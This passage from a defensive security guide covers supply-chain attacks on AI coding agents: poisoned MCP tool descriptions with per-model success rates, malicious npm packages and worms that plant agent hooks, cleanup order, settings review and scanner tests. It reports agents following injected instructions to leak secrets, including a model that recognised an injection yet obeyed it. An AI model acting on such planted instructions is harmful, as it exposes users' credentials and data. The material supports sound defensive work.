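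These figures could overstate or understate real harm. MCPTox recorded the calls that models proposed, some of which a permission prompt might have stopped. But it also counted an attack as failed when the model called the poisoned tool itself, which happened in 18.9% of failures.

A user may not notice a successful attack, because the agent often completes the requested task too. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested Cline, a coding agent, on 32 poisoning cases with older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. In the categories for command execution, code injection and leaked information, the agent completed the user's request in at least 81% of runs, and usually in more than 95%.

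In a more recent study, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) let the agents carry out the tool calls. They connected each agent to a legitimate server and a malicious one, planted a secret in its workspace, and recorded what reached a web server they controlled. They ran 45 attacks on 18 models through 11 agent-building frameworks and OpenAI's plain API between 22 and 24 July 2026.

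| Model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
| - | - |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The overall rate was 22.9%. In about one in eight successful attacks, the secret reached the researchers' web server. In most of the others, the agent made a tool call aimed at the attacker, but the tool only recorded the attempt.

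Choosing a newer or larger model doesn't reliably help. MCPTox found that more capable models were often easier to manipulate, and turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against one small Qwen model from 14.0% to 41.8%. In the 2026 tests, Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared two generations of models on tools offered to browser agents. The average attack success rate was 13 to 18 percentage points lower for the newer models in three of its five tests of misleading descriptions, and unchanged in the other two.

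Even the lowest rates don't justify skipping the review. Shaikh and Montaruli used published attack techniques, which some models may have seen in training, and an attacker can try new ones. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still followed it. The study didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, whose permission systems might block some of these calls.

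None of the frameworks checked the content of the descriptions. The researchers built a simple scanner for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks but also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they mentioned another tool by name. The attacks it missed included instructions phrased as policy, text in other languages and instructions in a tool's results.

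The researchers sent five reports of such problems to four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft said the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. This is close to Anthropic's position on trust prompts, and it means that whoever approves the server has to check it.

### postmark-mcp turns malicious

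On 15 September 2025, a developer unconnected with the email delivery service Postmark published the npm package postmark-mcp, copied from Postmark's own MCP server on GitHub. Two days later, version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address, according to The Hacker News (2025). OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) confirms the version.

The security company Koi noticed the change when its monitoring system flagged the new version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) found that the package was gone from npm by that day, so the malicious versions were available for about eight days at most. Installed copies kept forwarding emails until users removed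 them.

Snyk's dates put all 15 clean versions of the package within about two days, whereas Koi's account suggests that they earned users' trust over a long period. Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked every day rests on guesses about how many people used the package and how much they sent. Koi assumed 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643. Koi sells protection against such packages, so it benefits if the incident looks large.

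The model received no sign of the attack, because the email tool still worked and reported success as before. Snyk recommends its own scanner for MCP servers, but acknowledges that this attack used a backdoor in the code, not a poisoned prompt. Comparing tool descriptions would not have revealed the backdoor, because the only notable difference Snyk found between the last clean version and 1.0.18 was in the code that sends the email.

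### An approval procedure

Suppose the developers of the library's room-booking website want an MCP server that lets their agent query the bookings database. A local server returns its descriptions only once it is running, so the developers have to start it before they can review the descriptions it returns.

1. Identify the publisher. Start from the database maker's own documentation and follow its link to the server, since a search by name can lead to an imitation. Postmark says it had never published its MCP server on npm before the incident, so its documentation couldn't have led anyone to the fake. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded a package that imitated the name of the official server for the Postgres database and sent information about the machine to an outsider during installation. NSA adds that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers.

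2. Fix the version. Specify an exact release in the launch command, and read its code before accepting it. A genuine publisher isn't enough. In November 2025, a new wave of the Shai-Hulud worm infected the MCP server package of Postman, a company that makes tools for developers (OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) has the details). Only versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 were affected, so a team that had fixed an earlier one was safe.

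3. Read the launch command. Check which program it starts, every argument and any environment variables, and read it again whenever the entry changes. The commit that changes it needs the same scrutiny as a commit that adds a hook.

4. Record the tool descriptions. Start the server in a disposable environment without real credentials, and save the full text, including the explanations of inputs. Look for instructions about other tools, unrelated files or what to tell the user. Use an editor that displays invisible characters. Attacks hidden in such characters never succeeded in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, but an honest publisher has little reason to include them.

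5. Compare after each update. Check the new code and descriptions against the saved ones. A hash of each description makes it possible to repeat the check automatically at every connection, which would also catch a server that changes its text without an update. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend that frameworks do this, and they found that agents request the list at most once per session, so the check costs little.

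6. Grant the narrowest credentials. The booking agent probably needs a database account that can only read, and a test copy of the data may be enough. NSA describes how GitHub's MCP server could act with all of a user's access, which let malicious tools copy material from private repositories into public ones.

The table applies the procedure to the cases above.

| Case | Step that would have caught it | A step that would have missed it |
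| - | - | - |
| MCPoison | Reading the launch command after each change | Recording descriptions, because the command runs before the server returns any |
| Invariant Labs' adding tool, and the poisoned tools in MCPTox | Recording the full descriptions and reading them | Reading the launch command |
| The WhatsApp demonstration | Comparing descriptions at every connection | Recording them only at installation |
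| postmark-mcp | Identifying the publisher, or comparing the code after the update | Comparing descriptions |
| The imitation Postgres server | Identifying the publisher | Fixing the version, if the team had already chosen the wrong package |
| Postman's infected server | Fixing an earlier version | Identifying the publisher |

Pinning the version would have protected postmark-mcp users only if they had installed the package in its first two days, because later users would probably have pinned a malicious version.

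Nobody can approve a tool's results in advance, because they depend on what the server finds. A booking record might contain text that a member of the public typed, including instructions to the model. Narrow credentials limit what the model can do if it obeys those instructions, as long as the reviewer counts the credentials of every server connected in the same session. The library's developers could disconnect the email server while the agent works on bookings.

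Narrow credentials can't stop a server from misusing the access it needs for its job. An email server must be able to send email, so even the narrowest key would have let postmark-mcp copy each message. The NSA also recommends a filter that restricts which outside addresses a server can contact. That wouldn't have stopped the copies either, because postmark-mcp sent them through Postmark's own service, which the filter would have had to allow.

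## Finding and removing hooks planted by malicious packages

Users of postmark-mcp could stop the leak by removing the package. Removing the package was not enough for several other npm packages in 2026, because they also changed the settings of coding agents. During installation, such a package runs a one-time command that adds a hook to the project or the user's home directory. Uninstalling the package deletes its own files but not the hook, which can start the same malware again in every later session.

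### Cline 2.3.0 installs another agent

An early case left behind a whole agent instead of a hook. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program of Cline, an open-source coding agent. The maintainers found one change from the previous release, an added install script that installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent, according to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). Removing Cline didn't remove OpenClaw. The maintainers published a clean version about eight hours later. Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026) puts downloads of the altered version at about 4,000.

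The maintainers' advisory rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software. Likhith, writing for the monitoring company StepSecurity, considers it dangerous to install without the user asking for it, since it can use the terminal, read the whole disk and keep a service running in the background. Likhith also mentions a critical flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the script fetched the newest version, which no longer had it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reports that Cline found no evidence that the release exposed user data.

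StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. An automated process had published earlier versions with provenance, a signed record of the repository and build that produced a package, but someone published this one by hand without it. The script added no hook, so a check of the agent's settings would have found nothing. OpenClaw would have appeared in a list of npm's globally installed packages.

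On 1 January, Adnan Khan, an outside researcher, had reported that strangers could steal Cline's publishing credentials through a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming bug reports. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) acknowledges that the company didn't act until Khan went public on 9 February, and that it then deleted the wrong npm token. The npm page it used to check showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. Khan's account, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan), adds that Khan passed on an anonymous claim on 10 February that some of the credentials were still valid. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

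### Mini Shai-Hulud reaches TanStack

TanStack maintains JavaScript libraries, one of which is downloaded more than 12 million times a week. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker ran code inside the project's release process rather than stealing an npm token. The malicious versions therefore carried valid provenance, and the check that exposed Cline 2.3.0 would not have caught them.

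Like the original Shai-Hulud, the malware was a worm that spread through its victims' other packages. TanStack's figures are reliable because the maintainers scanned all 295 of their packages. The total for the whole wave is less certain because Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) gives 373 malicious versions of 169 packages in one place and more than 200 additional packages in another.

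The attribution is also uncertain. The attack was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which began in April with packages related to the software company SAP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. Snyk reports that StepSecurity attributes the TanStack attack to a group called TeamPCP, and that the group has claimed it. The security company Socket only suspects TeamPCP, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* also attributes the original Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 to TeamPCP, but Snyk doesn't.

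Snyk found that the malware added hooks to the project's Claude Code settings. These hooks started a copy of the malware whenever the agent used a tool. The malware also added a VS Code task that ran when someone opened the folder. Either could reinfect the machine after the developer removed the package. The malware also searched Claude Code's saved conversations for credentials, so a key a developer had pasted into a prompt was at risk.

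Another planted program, a token monitor that ran as a background service, checked once a minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If GitHub rejected the token, the monitor deleted the user's home directory.

People outside TanStack noticed the attack first, and the post-mortem lists "no internal alerting" among the project's failings. Its summary credits Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity with finding the attack, but its timeline credits a researcher called carlini. It also gives the detection delay as about 20 minutes, although the timeline puts carlini's report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious versions. Snyk says automated analysis had flagged every malicious version within six minutes of publication. TanStack thinks it was lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, which drew attention to the attack.

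The alarm came quickly, but TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to remove the malicious versions because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on. Meanwhile, people could still install most of those versions. npm 12, released two months later, would by default have refused the Git dependency that these packages used to start the malware.

After a malicious package added a hook, a developer who checked Git's list of new and changed files before the next commit might have noticed a Claude Code settings file that nobody on the team had written. By then the malware had already searched for credentials, but removing the hook would have kept the malware from running again. Reviewing agent settings could not have identified the malicious packages before registry scanners did, because the hooks appeared only after someone had installed a package.

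Defenders also had some warning before the TanStack attack. Snyk lists a wave 12 days earlier, on 29 April, as the campaign's first to plant hooks in Claude Code's settings. According to Pico's *323 npm Packages Compromised in 39 Minutes*, one compromised npm account published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in under 40 minutes on 19 May, and the malware again installed a session-start hook.

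### The packages around MAL-2026-3648

OSV's *Malicious code in auth-javascript (npm)* (2026) is the registry record, MAL-2026-3648, for the npm package auth-javascript. It is dated 13 May, describes three malicious packages from one account, and credits SafeDep with the discovery. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* lists those three and two more from a second account. All five appeared on npm within an hour, under names that imitated packages from Microsoft and the database company Supabase. Neither source includes download figures or the length of time the packages were public before SafeDep found them.

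Each package contained the same malicious program, which ran during installation, and a Claude Code settings file with a hook to run it again at session start. The settings file was in the package's own folder, but Claude Code reads project settings from the project's folder. The hook would probably have run only if someone started Claude Code inside the package or copied the file to the project, a possibility that SafeDep mentions in its clean-up advice. SafeDep also says the program ran every time the developer started Claude Code in the project, which may overstate what the hook could do.

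The program itself was the greater danger. In June, Google's open-source security team updated the record to identify the package as part of a campaign called IronWorm. The campaign's malware steals developers' credentials, uses them to push malicious updates to the victim's repositories, and can hide its processes and network connections on Linux.

SafeDep's scanning flagged this package, but a person could also have caught it by reading the list of its contents, which npm can show before installation. The list would have included a 4.5 MB file in a Claude Code settings folder, which a login library doesn't need.

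Other packages write to the home directory. OSV's *Malicious code in claude-all-config (npm)* (2026) describes one that changed the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex and Kiro during installation. Among other changes, it added an MCP server connected to the package author's Telegram account. A developer who checked only the current project would have missed it. OSV's *Malicious code in claude-cup (npm)* (2026) describes a package whose hooks collected credentials at every Claude Code tool call.

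### Miasma puts the hooks in repositories

In May 2026, TeamPCP publicly released the code for the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*. Anyone could then build a similar worm, so the code alone no longer identifies the attacker. One such worm, Miasma, infected 32 of Red Hat's npm packages on 1 June, and NSFOCUS counts more than 90 malicious versions.

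Two days later the worm was writing directly to source repositories. Florescu (2026), who maintains several open-source projects, reports that it pushed the same commit to five of them within 49 seconds. The commit added a credential stealer and settings that started it when someone opened the project in VS Code, Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini CLI, or ran the tests. GitHub then suspended Florescu's account. SafeDep eventually counted 121 affected repositories.

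In the TanStack wave, a malicious package planted a hook on the machine that installed it. Miasma reversed that order. An attacker who already had a maintainer's credentials could put the hook in a repository, and developers received it without installing a malicious package. SafeDep points out that someone who pulls such a commit into a folder they already trust sees no trust prompt.

The worm reached Microsoft on 5 June. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that an attacker used a contributor's account to push a malicious commit to Azure/durabletask, and that GitHub then disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. By OpenSourceMalware's count, disabling them took 105 seconds. The detailed analyses describe a malicious commit in only one of the 73, although TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* and The Next Web's *Self-replicating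 Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* describe them all as victims of the worm. Microsoft told The Hacker News (2026) that it had removed "some repositories" while it investigated, which doesn't settle how many the worm had infected.

The shutdown itself stopped deployments at companies that use one of the disabled repositories, Azure/functions-action, to deploy their software. OpenSourceMalware found that developers complained before Microsoft explained anything. A Microsoft employee first suggested that the cause was a violation of GitHub's policies and, 12 minutes later, an "internal management issue". SC Media reported that Microsoft notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded the affected content. BleepingComputer's *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware* reported that all the repositories were back and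 considered clean by 9 June.

The same contributor's account had been involved in an attack on 19 May, when someone published three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask package for Python. Either Microsoft hadn't replaced all the stolen credentials in the 17 days between the attacks, or the attacker had stolen new ones. As with Cline, an incomplete response to the first attack may have allowed the second.

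*GitHub nukes 70 Microsoft repos, breaks pipelines, suspected worm infections* (Jones, 2026) reports that GitHub's own alarms led to the takedown. Reading agent settings would have helped more in this incident than in the other three. *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories* (Pires, Zi and colleagues) reports that the durabletask commit added hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a VS Code task, and the malware they started. Anyone who read the list of changed files would have had reason to question the commit.

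The attacker gave the commit a false date in March 2020 and put it in a dormant branch, which made it unlikely that anyone would read it (SafeDep, *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*). An automatic alert for any change to an agent's settings, on any branch, would have been more reliable than a person reading the recent history. Miasma also returned to npm. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* describes an attack on 24 June that infected more than 20 package versions in under three seconds.

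### Where to look for planted entries

The table lists what these packages and worms left behind. Anyone cleaning up after one of them should check every row, because the malware changes between waves of attacks.

| Place | What to look for | Seen in |
| - | - | - |
| Agent settings in the project | Hooks at session start or on tool calls; Cursor rules that tell the agent to run a file | TanStack wave, Miasma |
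| VS Code tasks | A task that runs when the folder opens | TanStack wave, Miasma |
| Agent settings in the home directory | Hooks and MCP servers the user didn't add | claude-all-config |
| Background services and machine-wide packages | The token monitor; an unexpected agent | TanStack wave, Cline 2.3.0 |
| GitHub workflow files | A new workflow that looks like a code scan but sends out the repository's secrets | TanStack wave |
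| package.json, composer.json and Gemfile | A new command at install or test | Miasma |
| Installed packages' own folders | Agent settings inside a library | MAL-2026-3648 |
| Old and unused branches | Recent changes with old dates | Miasma |

Searching for known malicious files isn't enough, because SafeDep warns that the attackers behind Miasma rebuild the malware for each wave, which changes its hash. The malware is also too large for GitHub's code search to index, but the search does return the small settings files that start it. Whoever makes a commit can choose its date, so investigators should rely on the hosting site's record of when each push arrived.

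### Cleaning up in the right order

The advisories for the TanStack attack conflict on when to replace credentials. Snyk warns people to disable the token monitor before revoking their GitHub token, because revoking it may cause the monitor to delete the home directory. Borecraft (2026), a personal website, gives the same warning. TanStack told anyone who had installed an affected version to replace their credentials, and Socket said to do so immediately. TanStack's post-mortem doesn't mention the planted hooks or the monitor, so a developer who followed only the maintainers' advice could have triggered the deletion.

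Waiting is also risky, because the attacker can use the stolen credentials in the meantime. Shutting down the affected machines resolves most of the conflict, because the monitor can't delete anything while its machine is off, and a colleague can replace the credentials from another computer.

1. Isolate the machine. Shut it down or disconnect it from every network, and do the same with any other computer or build server that installed the package. Blocking only GitHub is riskier, because the monitor might mistake the filter's refusal for a revoked token. Ask colleagues not to pull from the affected repositories, and not to revoke GitHub tokens until every affected machine is off or disconnected.

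2. Keep evidence. Copy the disk before deleting anything, preferably without starting the operating system on it, since logging in could start the monitor. The lockfile, which records the exact version of each dependency, shows whether the project used a malicious release. The agent's saved conversations show which credentials the malware could have read there. SafeDep also recommends checking network logs for earlier connections to the attacker's server.

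3. Disable anything that still runs by itself. Do this while the machine is offline, starting with the token monitor. Snyk gives instructions for Linux and macOS. If a colleague has already revoked the GitHub token, the monitor must be gone before the machine reconnects.

4. Check the settings. Use a plain text viewer for every place in the table, in the home directory and in each project opened since the installation. Claude Code's hooks menu is the wrong tool here, because opening it means starting Claude Code, which can run the planted hook. For the same reason, don't ask the agent to find or remove the hook.

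5. Remove the planted entries and the package. Correct the lockfile as well, or the next installation may bring the package back. Remove malicious commits from every branch and tell people who have copies of the repository. For Cline 2.3.0, the maintainers advised only updating Cline and uninstalling OpenClaw. Registry advisories for malicious packages are stricter. OSV's *Malicious code in claud-code (npm)* (2026) describes an affected computer as "fully compromised", and OffSeq's *Malicious code in myclaude-code (npm)* suggests rebuilding it or restoring a backup known to be good. That is the safer choice after IronWorm, which can hide from the person looking for it. A backup made after the installation may contain the hook, so check its agent settings before restoring it.

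6. Replace credentials from a clean machine. Snyk puts npm publishing rights first, then GitHub tokens, then cloud and server credentials, and includes any secret that appears in Claude Code's saved conversations. The first two are what the worm uses to spread. Afterwards, confirm that each old credential no longer works. Cline relied on a page that listed active tokens, and the page didn't show the one that mattered.

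7. Reopen the agent last. First compare the project's settings with the last commit that someone reviewed, and account for every hook and task. Then open one project, without production credentials, and look at the agent's list of active hooks before giving it any work. If an unexplained hook appears, disconnect the machine and return to the search, because something on it may still be writing to the settings.

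## Reviewing changes, and what reviewers and scanners catch

A suspected North Korean group broke into cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe, then changed the Claude Code settings in the firms' internal repositories so that the agent downloaded a backdoor. Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed this on 16 November 2026 in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, its quarterly report on the misuse of AI. Because teams shared the changed files, a second person could have read the change before anyone's agent acted on it. Colleagues don't get that chance when a package plants a hook in someone's home directory.

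### What a second reviewer would have seen

According to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026), the attackers first used fake recruiter profiles and fake video-call services to persuade employees to run a supposed technical fix, which launched the attackers' code. They then moved into the firms' repositories and altered the settings, according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026). The settings file therefore spread an intrusion that had already begun. Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, mentions multiple intrusions of this kind.

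KIberblick's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) points out that the attack needed no flaw in Claude Code. Anyone who checked out an altered repository and started Claude Code there downloaded the backdoor, probably without being prompted again if they had already trusted the folder.

A required second reviewer would have seen a change to a settings file that made Claude Code download a program. Outsiders can't easily judge how suspicious the change looked because, as KIberblick notes, Google names neither the type of hook nor any traces of the backdoor that other firms could search for. A reviewer could easily have questioned a command that fetched a file from an unknown address, but if the command only ran a script with an ordinary name, the reviewer would have had to open the script.

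The change's apparent author might also have misled the reviewer. EconoTimes reports that the group labelled its GitHub access tokens as Microsoft Copilot to blend in. Many firms expect an AI assistant to be active in their repositories.

Neither EconoTimes nor KIberblick says whether the firms required a second approval for changes. That requirement helps only if the hosting site enforces it, because otherwise an attacker with a stolen token can push the change directly. Even then, an attacker who controls two employees' accounts can propose a change with one and approve it with the other. Limiting approval to a few named people makes that harder.

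### Approving a change to agent settings

KIberblick and Tenable advise teams to review agent settings the way they review code. For a file that starts commands, this review involves five things.

1. Name the owners. GitHub lets a repository list owners for particular files and can require one of them to approve any change there. KIberblick recommends such an entry for agent settings, so that nobody changes them in passing, and Tenable wants the same sign-off as for workflow files. The entry should cover every file in the inventory, the scripts that hooks call, and the list of owners itself, because anyone who can edit that list can remove the rule. A team needs at least two owners, so that neither has to approve their own change.

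2. Put the change in its own pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can discuss before they merge it. One new line in a settings file is easy to overlook beside 600 lines of application code. An automatic check can reject a request that mixes the two.

3. Ask for a reason. The author should write down what the hook does, at which event, and why the team needs a hook for it. The reviewer can then compare the code with the stated purpose. A hook that formats files has no obvious need to contact a server or read an access key.

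4. Read everything the command runs, including each script and the files it loads. If one of them calls a package, the reviewer should record whether anyone has read that version.

5. Approve again when any part changes. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a finding by Hereiz and colleagues that instruction files and scripts inside plugin skills tend to change together. An approval that covers only one of them may soon be out of date.

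Hashes can automate part of the last step. Tenable advises teams to store a hash of each agent settings file, check the files against those hashes before any agent runs in the build pipeline, and stop the pipeline if a hash differs. The scripts that hooks call need hashes too.

The team's approved hashes also belong somewhere that developers' machines can't write to. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, presents a tool that checks agent definitions against recorded hashes. Madatha warns that the tool's default record detects accidental corruption but not deliberate forgery by a program running under the same user account. Malware on a developer's machine can forge the record this way.

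Tenable suggests generating the hashes when a team sets up a repository. If the repository already contains hooks, someone should read them first, or the hashes will just record whatever is there. KIberblick recommends checking the settings file's history on every branch to find which hooks exist and who added them.

### How often people review these files

No published study seems to measure how often a second person reviews a change to agent settings. *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025) analysed 328 Claude Code configuration files but left pull request discussions of them to future work. Tenable states that teams rarely review these files but gives no data. The closest studies measure how often the files change or how people review other kinds of work.

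Madatha counted commits to 6,145 agent configuration files in public GitHub repositories. About 58% of the files had exactly one commit, compared with 14% of GitHub workflow files. Much of that gap comes from age, since the median agent file was four months old and the median workflow file was 17 months old. After adjusting for age, the median was 0.4 commits a month for agent files and 0.6 for workflow files, or 0.75 for workflow files created since the start of 2024.

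These figures count revisions, not reviews, and a file with many commits may have been reviewed less carefully than a file with one. The sample also mixes instruction files with settings that can start commands. Still, the procedure above seems manageable, because 0.4 commits a month is about five a year for each file.

Madatha found that about 10% of the files compared were exact copies of a file in another repository, even after adjusting for repositories copied through GitHub itself. Madatha presents this as a finding about agent configuration, but the comparison also included workflow files. A team that copies a settings file from elsewhere also copies its hooks, which the original project may never have reviewed, so a copied file should go through the same approval as a new one.

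*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports a different pattern. Of the roughly 100 instruction files in its sample, only 24 had a single commit, while 31 had between 11 and 20. All 24 belonged to projects that were still making changes. Whether agent files count as neglected therefore depends a good deal on the files and projects sampled.

There is better evidence on how people review agent-written code. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that 79% of agent-written pull requests in one dataset, and 49% in another, merged without any comment or review round from an outsider. After controlling for size and project popularity, it found that an agent's pull request had 64% lower odds of human review than a person's. Someone may read a change without commenting, so the share of changes that nobody read is presumably lower. The finding is still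 a concern for settings, because a coding agent can propose a new hook like any other edit.

Reviewers may look at configuration slightly more closely than at other code. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found that 67.8% of agents' pull requests that changed workflow files were merged, compared with 71.8% of those that didn't. The study suggests closer scrutiny as a reason, but the changes could also have been worse. Copilot was an exception, as its pull requests had a merge rate almost 16 percentage points higher when they changed workflow files.

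A team can check its own review habits by listing every change to its agent settings in the past year and counting how many had approval from someone other than the author before they merged. It should also count direct pushes, which leave no pull request. Approval doesn't prove that anyone read the change, so a harder test is to ask the approver what the hook does without letting them look it up.

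### How often a malicious hook works

Li and colleagues, whose tests recorded no explicitly blocked attack, also measured what happens once a malicious hook is in place. Their September 2026 study used a testing program called HookPry to run 40 attack cases on each of 25 combinations of harness and model, for 1,000 runs in total. Every run used a temporary environment with fake files and credentials. A run counted as a success only if a separate check confirmed the attack's full effect.

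The attack had its full effect in 770 runs, or 77.0%. It partly worked in 34 and failed in 196.

| Harness | Share of runs with the full effect |
| - | - |
| Claude Code | 52.5% |
| Codex | 65.0% |
| OpenHarness | 71.7% |
| OpenClaw | 81.9% |
| OpenCode | 90.6% |
| WorkBuddy | 90.8% |
| Hermes | 92.5% |

The success rate on Codex was the same with every model tested, and on Claude Code it barely varied. On OpenHarness it ranged from 62.5% to 85.0% across models, mainly because some hooks run only when the model calls a tool, and models differ in how they use tools.

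The success rate also depended on the attacker's aim. Averaged across harnesses, attacks that raised the attacker's privileges worked in 93.5% of runs, and attacks that collected credentials worked in 85.0%. Attempts to set up remote control worked in only 41.7%, which the researchers attributed to network rules, file restrictions and isolation. Reviewers should therefore take a hook that reads credentials at least as seriously as one that opens a connection.

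The ranking of harnesses is a weak guide to which one to buy. In a separate experiment on Claude Code, with different cases and a different model, hooks succeeded in 46 of 50 runs (92.0%), compared with 52.5% in the table. The result therefore depends heavily on which attacks the researchers choose. No people took part in the tests, so the figure for Codex doesn't measure how often a user would have refused the hook when Codex asked for approval.

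In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues compared two ways of using a hook. They took 50 poisoned MCP tool descriptions from MCPTox and had Claude Code hooks add the text to what the model read, so the attack worked only if the model acted on it. This succeeded in 28 of 50 cases, compared with 46 of 50 for hooks that carried out the same aims directly. The researchers attribute the difference to the model's role, since a direct hook doesn't depend on what the model does.

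That explanation is probably partly right, but in 12 of the 22 failures the hook never started, so the model's judgement played no part. When the hook did start, the attack succeeded in 28 of 38 cases (74%). The model's judgement seems to have stopped about a quarter of the attacks that reached it, which is some protection but much less than the headline figures suggest.

Li and colleagues also report that the attack success rate falls from 92.0% to zero if a plugin's new hooks can't inherit the approval that users gave the plugin earlier. The zero follows from the design of the test, because a hook that isn't allowed to load can't do anything. The researchers call the result structural and don't present it as the outcome of runs. It supports the logic of asking again for each new hook, as Codex does, but it doesn't show how many malicious hooks people would approve if asked, which is the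 number a company would want to know.

All these rates assume the user has installed the plugin and received the bad update. The study has no data on how many users would meet either condition, so readers cannot estimate the number of victims from these rates.

### Three scanners and 80 plugins

The same study tested whether static scanners could tell malicious plugins from harmless ones. For each of the 40 cases, Li and colleagues built a malicious bundle and paired it with a harmless one that used the same lifecycle event. They removed names and comments that would have revealed which bundle was malicious. Each bundle contained a description, the hook settings and the files the hook used.

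The researchers tried three scanners. Microsoft Defender is ordinary antivirus software. Semgrep is a code-analysis tool, which they ran with five general rules. HookPolicy is a set of eight rules they wrote specifically for hooks.

| Scanner | Malicious bundles caught, of 40 | Benign bundles flagged, of 40 |
| - | - | - |
| Microsoft Defender | 0 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 19 | 0 |
| HookPolicy | 20 | 0 |
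| All three together | 21 | 0 |

Combining the scanners barely helped. Semgrep and HookPolicy caught 18 of the same bundles, so running both would have caught only one or two more than running either alone. Nineteen malicious bundles passed all three scanners. Adding similar rules might therefore keep catching attacks that are already easy to find.

Defender flagged none of the files, probably because antivirus software mainly recognises known malware and suspicious behaviour, and these were new files that nobody ran during the scan. It might have reacted once a hook started to act. Even so, a company can't treat a clean antivirus scan of a plugin folder as a review of the hooks in it.

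The test has other limits. All 80 bundles were synthetic, and the people who wrote the attacks also wrote HookPolicy and chose the Semgrep rules. They didn't test any tool that runs the plugin and monitors it, or any commercial scanner made for agent plugins. With 40 samples, HookPolicy's recall of 50.0% has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 35.2% to 64.8%.

### Ten malicious updates among 10,000

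Recall alone is a poor guide to how a scanner performs in daily use, because performance also depends on how rare attacks are. In an invented example, a large company receives 10,000 plugin updates in a year, and 10 of them are malicious.

The three scanners together caught 21 of 40 malicious bundles, or 52.5%. At that rate, they would catch about 5 of the 10 malicious updates. Because the sample is small, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 67%, so they might catch anywhere from 4 to 7.

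False alarms are harder to estimate because the scanners were tested on only 40 benign bundles. They flagged none of them, but a scanner with a modest false-alarm rate could do the same by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0 to 8.8%. Across the 9,990 harmless updates, that would mean anywhere from no false alarms, in which case every alert would be real, to about 880.

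In that case the company's reviewers would face about 885 alerts, of which 5 were real. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take nearly 150 hours to check, and people who have just dismissed a hundred false alarms may not read the next alert closely. The false-alarm rate could also be higher than 8.8%, because the interval allows only for chance. The benign bundles were simple and low-risk, while real plugins download tools, read keys and call outside services for legitimate reasons.

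About one update in 1,000 is malicious before any scan, compared with about one in 2,100 among updates that all three scanners pass. A clean result therefore roughly halves the risk. This makes scanning worthwhile if it takes little effort, but it is hardly a reason to skip reading a new hook.

### Larger tests of skill scanners

Researchers have tested more scanners on skills than on hooks. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. The researchers generated most of the malicious skills and kept only those whose attack worked when an agent ran them in an isolated environment. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test, run in November, with 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.

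The table gives selected results from both. The last two columns apply each scanner's rates to the same hypothetical set of 10,000 updates, 10 of them malicious.

| Scanner | Test | Recall | Benign skills flagged | Malicious updates caught | False alarms |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Sentry, with a language model | Guo and colleagues | 98.4% | 23.4% | 10 | 2,340 |
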